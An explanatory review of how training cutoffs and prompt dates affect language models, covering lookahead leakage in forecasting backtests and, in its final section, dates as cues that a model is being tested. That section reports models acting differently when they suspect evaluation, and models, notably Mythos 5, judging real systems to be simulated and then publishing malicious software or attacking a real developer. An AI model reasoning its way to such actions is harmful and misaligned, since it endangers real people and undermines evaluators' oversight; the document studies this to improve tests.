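A linear probe was trained to predict from a model's activations whether a fact had changed between the model's knowledge cutoff and April 2026. On facts left out of its training, the probe had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a changed fact gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing. Methods based on the model's confidence or the truth of its answer scored between 0.49 and 0.56; a model can be just as confident about a coach who has left as about one who hasn't.

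If a model's training data never mentioned a change, its activations can contain only indirect evidence of it, such as the fact that football clubs change coaches often or that someone's term was due to end. Elbadry and colleagues compared the probe with a rule based on how often such facts change. When they could check only 20% of the answers, the probe found 63% of the outdated facts and the rule found 49%. So the probe picks up more than the rate of change, though some models' training data may have included early reports of changes if it ran slightly past the assumed cutoff.

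The probe is worse at distinguishing an outdated answer from a correct answer about the past. For example, "Mark Carney" is the correct answer to who chaired the Bank of England in 2014, but is outdated for 2026. On questions about all years, the probe's AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98, but it could partly rely on the year in the question, since most questions about changed facts concerned recent years. The lower range of 0.80 to 0.93 comes from using only questions about years after the cutoff, which removes most of that shortcut but also nearly all the questions about the past.

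A second probe separated stale recall from confabulation with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. The activations therefore differ between outdated names and invented ones, even when the model states both with the same confidence. The models tested are small and older, and the experiment doesn't show that they use either signal when they answer. If they did, they would be less likely to name a departed coach as the current one.

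## Tests that ask a model to ignore what happened after a date

Most researchers who study forecasting prefer backtests to asking a model about the future and waiting for the results. In a backtest, they tell the model to forecast as of a past date and score it on outcomes they already know. This works well for an ordinary statistical model, which they can fit using only data from before that date. But a language model's training data usually includes text about the outcomes, so the model has to act as if it didn't know them. If it uses that knowledge despite the instructions, the result is called lookahead leakage.

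In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave Qwen3 Instruct US economic figures as of August 15, 2008, when inflation was 5.5%. They told it to use no knowledge from after that day and asked it to forecast inflation for July 2009. The model's answer began with the August figures, and its points about tight credit and weak demand would have been reasonable at the time. But it also referred to a "sharp drop in oil and commodity prices" in late 2008 and early 2009, although oil had only just begun to fall by August 15. It forecast inflation of 2.1%. Consumer prices fell by about 2% over the year to July 2009, so the forecast was about 4 points too high.

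Leakage can raise a score without leaving any such trace. Suppose a model remembers the outcomes of a share $m$ of yes-or-no questions and gets a share $a$ of the others right:

$$\text{score} = m + (1-m)\,a$$

If a model forecasts correctly 60% of the time ($a$) and remembers the outcomes of 30% of the backtest questions ($m$), it scores 72% in the backtest but only 60% on questions about the real future. The model can write a sensible argument for every answer, including the ones it remembers.

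Later events can influence a model's forecast without any deliberate lookup. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that training data often contain both a news item, such as a loan announcement, and later articles about the share price jump that followed. The model learns the two together, so the headline alone leads it to assign the jump a higher probability.

### What a prompt can make a model set aside

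In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested prompted cutoffs, which are instructions to answer as if the model's knowledge ended on an earlier date. They used 675 questions about facts, 303 about word meanings and 689 about events that a later event had changed. The table shows average success for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

| Knowledge to set aside | Example | Right answer | Success |
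|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | The US president, as of 2022 | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| A word's newer meaning | "TikTok", as of about 2010 | The sound of a clock | 70.0% |
| The cause of a later change | Year of the Tokyo Olympics, as of 2018 | 2020 | 19.2% |

The Olympics question is hard because it doesn't mention the pandemic. A model has to work out that the familiar answer, 2021, depends on something it was told to ignore.

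The result for word meanings is weaker than it looks. Gao and colleagues measured how close a definition $o$ was to the old and new meanings, using the similarity between their vectors:

$$r(o) = \frac{\cos(o, \text{old})}{\cos(o, \text{old}) + \cos(o, \text{new})}$$

A model passed if $r$ was higher with the cutoff than without it. A definition that changed at random would pass about half the time, and DeepSeek-V3 passed only 57% to 58% of the time.

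Reasoning models did much better on the third kind of question. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, compared with 14% to 20% for GPT-4o. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman note that following a cutoff also requires a model to tell which events came before it, and in their tests models ordered events much better when they used reasoning.

But asking an ordinary model to reason can make it less accurate. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, added "Let's think step by step" to the cutoff prompt, and GPT-4o's share of right answers on these questions fell from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suggest that the extra steps bring up facts from after the cutoff. When they instead had the model restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their years, in one short sentence each, the share rose to 66.4%.

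The results also depend heavily on the question format. With the same basic prompt, GPT-4o changed its answer on 56.7% of the questions in Asai and colleagues' version and 14.4% of those in the original. Asai and colleagues had dropped questions that some models got wrong without a cutoff, and they apparently offered more than two choices.

They also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before the event. The model answered correctly 72.0% of the time with the basic prompt and 89.5% with the two-step version. But the right answer was always "no", so a prompt that made the model say "no" more often would have scored well even if the model ignored the dates.

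### The same figures with a false date

Eliseev and Seleznev test for leakage without needing to know what a good forecast would be. In the first test, they give a model three figures (the Federal Reserve's interest rate, inflation and economic growth) and ask it to forecast one of them a year ahead. One prompt gives the figures' real date, while the other dates the same figures February 15, 2030. Both prompts tell the model to use no other knowledge from after a cutoff three years before the real date. A model that follows this instruction has the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should have the same distribution.

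They ran this for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt, on Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. If $F_{\text{real}}$ and $F_{\text{fake}}$ are the shares of forecasts at or below $x$, the difference is

$$D = \max_x \big|F_{\text{real}}(x) - F_{\text{fake}}(x)\big|$$

They shuffled the forecasts between the two groups 10,000 times to see whether $D$ was larger than chance would produce. All three models failed this test for all three variables, even after a correction for testing 80 dates. The largest differences were around the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic.

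The figures for November 2008 show that leakage can be hard to spot. Given the real date, DeepSeek-V3.1 usually answered that a recession was starting or under way, often without mentioning any event. It gave more weight to weak growth of 0.8% than to inflation of 3.7%, partly on the grounds that the interest rate was already very low. That reasoning is sensible, but the model rated inflation the bigger risk when it was given the same numbers with the date 2030.

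This shows that the models disobeyed the cutoff, but not that they knew the outcomes. For the November 2008 forecast, the cutoff was November 2005, and a human forecaster at the time would certainly have known about the three years in between. Eliseev and Seleznev read samples of the answers for November 2008 and May 2021 and found hardly any direct references to events after the forecast date. So failing the test doesn't show how much leakage would raise a backtest score.

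The second test moves the cutoff up to the real date of the figures, which allows the model to use everything known at that time. This introduces what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. Besides the three figures, a model has learned much else about May 2021, including the lockdowns and the government's response. It won't have that background for a date long after its training, so its backtest scores can overstate its future accuracy even if it never uses a later outcome. If a model passed the first test, a difference in the second would measure this bias. No model passed, so the differences in the second test could come from context bias or from the problem found in the first test.

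A false date can also affect forecasts by itself. For example, Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month in the prompt. To measure this effect, Eliseev and Seleznev set the cutoff at August 2025 and varied the forecast date up to 2035. The forecasts usually changed much less than they did between the real and fake dates, so sensitivity to the date can't explain most of the failures.

### Blurred memories of economic data

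Even a model that follows instructions may fail to separate later facts from those available before the cutoff. The Federal Reserve study *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on economic statistics, which agencies publish on known days and often revise. When asked for the first published figure for economic growth, the model gave answers best described as a mixture weighted 66% on the first figure and 34% on the revised one, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have known.

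Later quarters also seemed to affect the answers. Crane and colleagues told the model not to use data from after the quarter in question, then compared its errors with how far the next quarter's growth differed from professional forecasts. For 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, each percentage point of next-quarter growth above forecast raised the model's figure for the current quarter by about 0.16 points. This relationship appeared only after they controlled for current and past growth, and they call the evidence preliminary.

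They also asked which month's data would be the latest available at 5 p.m. on each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014. On 20.2% of days, most of the model's answers named unpublished data for at least one of 13 statistics, though for any single statistic this happened on fewer than 7% of days. The model was typically wrong by only a few days. In early January 2015, for example, its answers treated the December unemployment figures as already out, but the agency published them unusually late, on January 9.

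The model also often cited old data when newer figures were available. Telling it to name the newer month whenever it was at least 51% sure mostly replaced one kind of error with the other, making its answers more accurate for construction spending but less accurate for consumer prices.

### When the question gives the period away

Some leakage starts with a question that asks about an event after the cutoff date. Liu, Wei and colleagues (*ExAnte*, 2026) asked models for the exact dates of about 300 unexpected events, such as disasters and election results, and counted only events whose dates the model knew. They told each model that the current date was a week, a month or a year before the event. Even when also told not to use later information, GPT-4o gave the right date 38.0% of the time at one week, 9.5% at one month and 3.5% at one year. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 97.7%, 94.4% and 71.7% of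 the time.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble judging whether an event close to the cutoff came before or after it. That doesn't fit this task well, because a model that answers with a date a week after "today" has both dates in front of it. The wording may be a better explanation. Their sample question asks when the *Costa Concordia* ran aground, "causing 32 deaths". The past tense and the death toll are era cues that place the question after the event. If the stated date is only a week too early, the model may treat it as a slip, whereas a difference of a year looks deliberate. This is conjecture, and rewording the questions in the future tense would test it. (The sample also has a mistake. Its stated date is January 28, 2012, two weeks after the ship ran aground.)

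Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found less leakage when the cutoff was worded as "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than as "Assume today is May 1, 2009". A question about a later event can contradict the assumed date, but a limit on information still applies if the model infers that the event has happened. Putting the cutoff before the question also worked better than putting it after.

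In backtests of forecasting, the choice of questions can reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a model works out that researchers are scoring it in 2025, it can infer that the answer is "no", because she wouldn't have turned 100 until 2026. At least 10% of the questions in one published set were trivial for this kind of reason.

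Web search gives a model more cues about later events, even when the search engine returns only old pages. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned an article about the Electoral College. The article may have been written before 2020, but it ranked highly because of what happened at the US Capitol in 2021.

Data formats can also distort the results of these tests. Liu and colleagues asked for share prices of seven technology companies a year ahead and counted any forecast within 3% of the real price as leakage. Telling GPT-4o not to use later information cut its leakage from 86.6% to 7.2%, but its average distance from human analysts' forecasts rose from 72 to 491 dollars, more than almost any of these shares cost at the time. Amazon and Alphabet each split their shares 20 for 1 in mid-2022, so the model may have given prices in the thousands, as a forecaster in 2021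 would have done. If so, answers that followed the instruction would look far too high against today's price tables, which adjust old prices for the splits.

### Hiding names and dates

Masking is meant to remove the cues that let a model recall the outcome. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tests trading agents with real or disguised company names and real or disguised dates. To check the disguise, the researchers had ten attackers try to identify the company and date when both were hidden. The attackers recovered the two together in at most 1.5% of cases. News is much harder to disguise than market data, as the earlier experiment with masked company names showed.

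Masking also removes information that a forecaster could legitimately use. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) found that models predicted credit downgrades significantly better from original texts than from anonymised ones, and that lookahead leakage didn't explain the difference. Hiding numbers and names changed how the models read the rest of the text. A lower score after masking therefore doesn't measure the amount of leakage. Masking also can't remove general lessons a model has learned from later history, such as which kinds of company did well.

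### Using only later questions

Questions about events after the training cutoff avoid the problem if the cutoff is right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that published cutoffs are "more of a guideline than a guarantee". GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the system prompt put its cutoff in November, it gave the correct date, November 15. The press was already discussing a visit in October, so this answer doesn't prove that the training data ran past that month. A model's release date is a safer limit, provided the system prompt contains no later news.

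*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested whether prompting models to ignore later knowledge can replace questions resolved after their training cutoffs. It gave nine models 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before an earlier date. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on questions resolved before and after their cutoffs. The paper concludes that the instruction failed, but the two groups of questions come from different periods, so they may also differ in difficulty.

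The main drawback of waiting is a small sample. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) describes this as a trap, because long backtests are biased and the period after the cutoff is too short for reliable conclusions. With 100 yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 60% of the time will often score anywhere from 50% to 70%. A year of quarterly economic figures provides only four results. Scores from just after the cutoff may also overstate how well the model will do later, because its training data still covers the recent background.

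*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* proposes keeping the long backtest and correcting the model's forecast for its memory of past outcomes. The method searches for the instruction that best brings out this memory, then lowers the probability of answers the memory favours. It can correct only for memories that the instruction brings out.

### Training for the past

Another approach is to train a separate model for each cutoff, like the period-trained models described earlier. *DatedGPT* (2026) uses such models to measure leakage directly. For each year, a model trained only on earlier text and the newest model in the same family both score that year's headlines. The difference between their scores shouldn't help predict share returns unless the newer model is better in some other way or its training text covers what happened. For one family, PIT-4B, the difference strongly predicted returns,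 with a coefficient of 40.1 basis points (0.401%) and a t-statistic of 10.98. Better training data probably don't explain this, because the models trained only on earlier text performed about equally well from year to year after 2014.

Dated models lack most later knowledge, but misdated documents can still get into their training data. They are also far smaller than the leading commercial models, so a clean backtest of a small model is weak evidence of how well a large one forecasts.

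Ding and colleagues instead train an existing model to recognize leakage. They give it a question, a cutoff and a possible answer, and train it to reproduce GPT-5.4's critique of whether the answer uses later information. After training, the model answers questions without writing a critique. The table shows leakage for questions about the dates of events, with cutoffs 1, 14 and 30 days before the event, and for a task that asks for facts about a topic as of a given year.

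| Model | 1 day | 14 days | 30 days | Facts about a topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.8% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after critique training | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.4% | 65.7% | 62.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B after critique training | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.4% | 11.8% |

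The large drop on the event questions is hard to interpret. Every event came after the cutoff, so a model that always answered "I don't know" would have no leakage. The facts task is better evidence because a model can't do well on it by refusing. On that task, critique training reduced leakage by about 8 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger, and the share of claims supported by information from before the cutoff rose by 4 to 5 points. When Ding and colleagues replaced the critiques with critiques of factual accuracy alone, the smaller model's leakage went back up to 22.0%. The critiques about time therefore seem to matter, although more than a tenth of the claims still leaked. Adding event questions with cutoffs after the event would show whether the trained models compare the dates or have mainly learned to refuse.

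## Dates and period cues as signs of being tested

A backtest deliberately gives a model a false date. A model can also doubt a true date, and it may conclude that someone is testing it. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested rather than used. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one part of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, including when and where it is running.

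A model that knows its training cutoff and today's date can work out how long ago its training ended, and so whether its developer has probably released it. Developers run many of their tests before release, so the time since training ended is also evidence about whether the current conversation is a test.

### How a late date can look like a test

Suppose a prompt gives a date two years after a model's training cutoff. If two years have really passed, many of the model's facts are out of date and it should check them. If the prompt is fiction, the model can treat the date as part of the story. If someone made up the date for a test, the model may start to infer what the tester wants to see.

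Take only two possibilities, a test and real use. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{test} \mid \text{date}) = \frac{P(\text{test})\,P(\text{date} \mid \text{test})}{P(\text{test})\,P(\text{date} \mid \text{test}) + P(\text{use})\,P(\text{date} \mid \text{use})}$$

Suppose a model puts the chance that it is being tested at 10% before it reads the date (all the numbers here are invented). If dates this late have a probability of 0.3 in both tests and real use, the date is not evidence either way, and the estimate stays at 10%. If the model wrongly gives such dates a probability of 0.01 in real use, but still 0.3 in tests, its estimate rises to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.009), or about 77%.

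A model can mistake real use for a test if it has the wrong idea of when real use happens. A model that assumes the present date is its training cutoff will assign a low probability to almost every real conversation, because real conversations happen after the cutoff. Most models, when asked, place their cutoff too early. This causes a milder version of the same problem, because ordinary dates then seem further past the cutoff than they are.

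A date well after a model's training cutoff should often lower the estimated probability that the model is being tested. If the developer does most of its testing around the release, a date two years after the cutoff might appear in 5% of tests and 30% of real use. Seeing such a date would then lower the probability of a test from 10% to about 2%. This effect depends on how much testing outside researchers do later.

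The error gets much worse if the model counts the same surprise twice. A prompt from 2026 may contain a 2026 date, a news story from that year and the name of a new product. If the model treats the date and the news story as independent, and each as 30 times as likely in a test as in ordinary use, the odds that it is being tested go from 1:9 to 100:1, or 99%. But neither the story nor the product name is surprising once the model knows the year is 2026. Multiplying the evidence from "to-day" and "to-morrow" was misleading for the same reason.

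### Dates in models' reasoning

Gemini 3 gives the clearest examples of a date leading to suspicion of a test. In the exchange about the vice president in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, its reasoning treated the correct date as a sign of a simulation and included the phrase "being tested on my ability to handle 'future' or 'scenario-based' information". Product names can have a similar effect. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model was convinced that GPT-5 wasn't real. In another chat, when asked whether it was in an evaluation, it denied in its reasoning that Gemini 3 existed. These examples come from individual users, so they don't show how often this happens.

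Such doubts seem to come at least partly from fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* lists "date confusion" among three traits that Gemini has after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and other models don't. The researchers measured it with 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. They fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the OLMo 3 training set. The trait persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers to those prompts, but not when the answers were OLMo's original ones. Both versions started from the same base model, so pre-training data full of forecasts and fiction about later years can't be the whole explanation.

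Removing the prompts that mentioned dates hardly helped, so the researchers think the trait fits the rest of Gemini's persona well enough to come back even without those prompts.

The most serious cases come from cybersecurity tests in 2026, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the real internet open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognize the authorities that issued the sites' security certificates and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It published the package, and 15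 real systems installed it.

In another of these incidents, an internal research model considered whether it was inside a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA" of the internet. In a later set of simulated tests, Anthropic recorded a model arguing that the real year was 2025, so the certificates would have 2025 dates if the internet were real. The prompt had given the date as August 1, 2026. The model was right that it was in a simulation, but the same argument would have led it to conclude that the real internet was simulated too.

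Mythos 5 also attacked a real software developer during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later asked models whether the developer was real, and catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that he or she was not. The year 2026 came up in 12% of responses. In 1%, the model argued that separate sources agreeing on the date was a sign of a well-made simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that Mythos 5 came into use in June 2026, and that a lack of inconsistencies is evidence against a simulation.

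These incidents are only indirect evidence that dates cause suspicion of tests. The models already had the information that they were in an exercise, and their mistake was about whether their targets belonged to it. The date was also rarely the only argument. The rates in the catalogue add up to an average of about five invalid arguments per response. The most common, which appeared in 90% of responses, was that the developer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant.

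The date may have been more of an excuse than a reason. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The signs raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. Telling it outright that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package there, so its view of the situation mattered to some extent.

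No published study seems to isolate the effect of dates from other signs that a setting is artificial. A direct test would change only the date. Anthropic's replays come fairly close to this design, but the signs they added were details such as certificate information.

### How often models suspect a test

The table gives rates at which models suspect they are being tested, for any reason. An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the result in the first row from earlier work. The other rows are from Järviniemi and colleagues, who take the last one from OpenAI.

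| What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Simulated audits in which certain models voiced suspicion of a test | 17–21% |
| Runs in which Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test | 2% |
| Answers in which Mythos 5, asked afterwards, identified an alignment test | 45% |
| Runs in which GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated | 89% |
| Real internal use at OpenAI in which a model showed awareness of a simulation | 0.76% |

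The last row is the false alarm rate, since none of that traffic was simulated. It is low, but at a million conversations a day it would mean 7,600 mistakes a day.

The gap between 2% and 45% shows how much the result depends on the method. A model may suspect a test without writing that it does, and asking about a task's purpose may put the idea into its reasoning. *Comparative Analysis of Black Box Methods* found that searching a model's reasoning for signs of suspicion misses most evaluations. Probes of a model's activations can detect a distinction that the model doesn't put into words. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

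Many of these methods go back to the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. Some of its questions are about the model itself, including its training cutoff, which most later models get wrong. In others, the model reads a prompt and judges whether it is more likely to come from testing or deployment. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reproduces one of these prompts, a request for a lecture on a project-planning method.

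At first, even advanced models seemed bad at these questions. The forum post *Revising Stages-Oversight* traced many of GPT-4o mini's errors to a misunderstanding of the question, so the early scores probably understated the models' ability. Feng and colleagues later used 280 of the prompts to build a probe for QwQ-32B, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.814 on 120 other prompts. A probe like this could measure whether changing only the date in a prompt to a late one moves a model's activations towards "test".

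### When the date distorts the result

A model that suspects an alignment test may behave better than it would in real use. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that such suspicion partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, in 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. But the newer Claude models also recognized the alignment test much more often, so the researchers couldn't attribute the whole drop to better alignment.

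Models can also behave worse when they doubt that a situation is real. When Anthropic recreated the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and in all of those runs its reasoning treated the systems or the people as fake. A date that seems too late could therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the model infers that a tester is watching or that nobody can get hurt.

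A model that suspects it is being tested may also be more cautious without the suspicion causing the caution. Feng and colleagues found neurons whose activity changed when a model's reasoning mentioned a test, and held 5,000 of them at their usual level. The rate of such remarks, which had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8% across models and benchmarks, fell to at most 1.4%. QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, but the loss of these remarks explained only 4% to 10% of that drop. About half of it occurred because the same neurons also promote refusal directly. An experimenter who suppresses suspicion this way and sees less caution may therefore have suppressed some of the caution directly.

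A test can also go wrong when the model answers for a different year than the answer key assumes. Suppose a test written in 2024 asks for the current version of a programming tool, and nobody has updated the answer key. A model that is told the year is 2026 and gives the 2026 version is marked wrong, while one that ignores the date and gives the 2024 version is marked right. The test then rewards ignoring the date, which would cause trouble in real use.

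The date in a prompt affects a model's accuracy even when the right answer doesn't depend on it. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same questions using every date in 2024, changing only the date in the prompt. Accuracy differed between a model's best and worst dates by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions (2.5 on average) and up to 14 on school mathematics (7.8 on average).

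These figures compare the two most extreme days of a year, so they overstate the usual effect. For Llama 3.1 8B on one multiple-choice test, the scores on those days were 2.1 points apart, but the standard deviation was only 0.78% of the average score. Six different wordings of the system prompt produced the same amount of variation. For eight of the nine models, the mathematics scores also change in steps of about 0.76 points, which suggests that the test had only 132 questions.

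Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no trend over the year, and a date that helped one model was no more likely than chance to help another. The date apparently acted like any other small change to the prompt, with no sign that models treated some days as more suspicious. The experiment covered only 2024, though, so it can't show what happens when a date is years past a model's cutoff.

### Checks for test designers

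Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the prompt, or fixing it and reporting it with the results. This suits mathematics tests but is less suitable for tests of behaviour, because many real applications state a date, and without one the model has to infer one. Since no single date is the fair choice, running the test under several dates and averaging the scores would be better than fixing one, if the budget allows.

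Dates in a test should fall within the period when the model will be in use, roughly from its release to its retirement. They should also agree with each other. If the system prompt gives a date in 2026 but every email in a simulated inbox is from 2024, the mismatch is good evidence of a test. Designers can check file times, software versions, security certificates, search results and the answer key against the stated date.

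A copy of the tested model can look for artificial details that a test's designers missed. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' method, one model invents the scenario step by step, and a copy of the tested model criticizes anything in each step that looks artificial. The first model then rewrites the step, and the copy picks the version that seems more like real use. The method runs four of these chains in parallel, each with two rounds of criticism. The researchers then showed the tested model an audit and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 26% of the time, up from 10%, and GPT-5.5 picked it 6% of the time, up from 1%.

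Despite the improvement, the rewritten audits strayed further from the situation they were meant to test, especially with GPT-5.5 as the critic. In coding tests, running the model inside software that programmers really use, such as Claude Code, also helped. Neither method specifically addresses dates. If the audits and the real conversations they are compared with come from different years, a model could tell them apart by era alone, so the two sets should match in date.

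A designer can check whether the date affects a test's results by running the test with dates from just after the model's training cutoff to two or three years later, keeping everything else the same. At each date, the designer would record the model's behaviour and any suspicion in its reasoning that it is being tested, and would ask it what the task was for only after the task is over. Running ordinary requests with the same dates would show how often the model wrongly suspects a test. Training can also make a model's behaviour depend on what year it appears to be, and a test that uses only one date could miss this.
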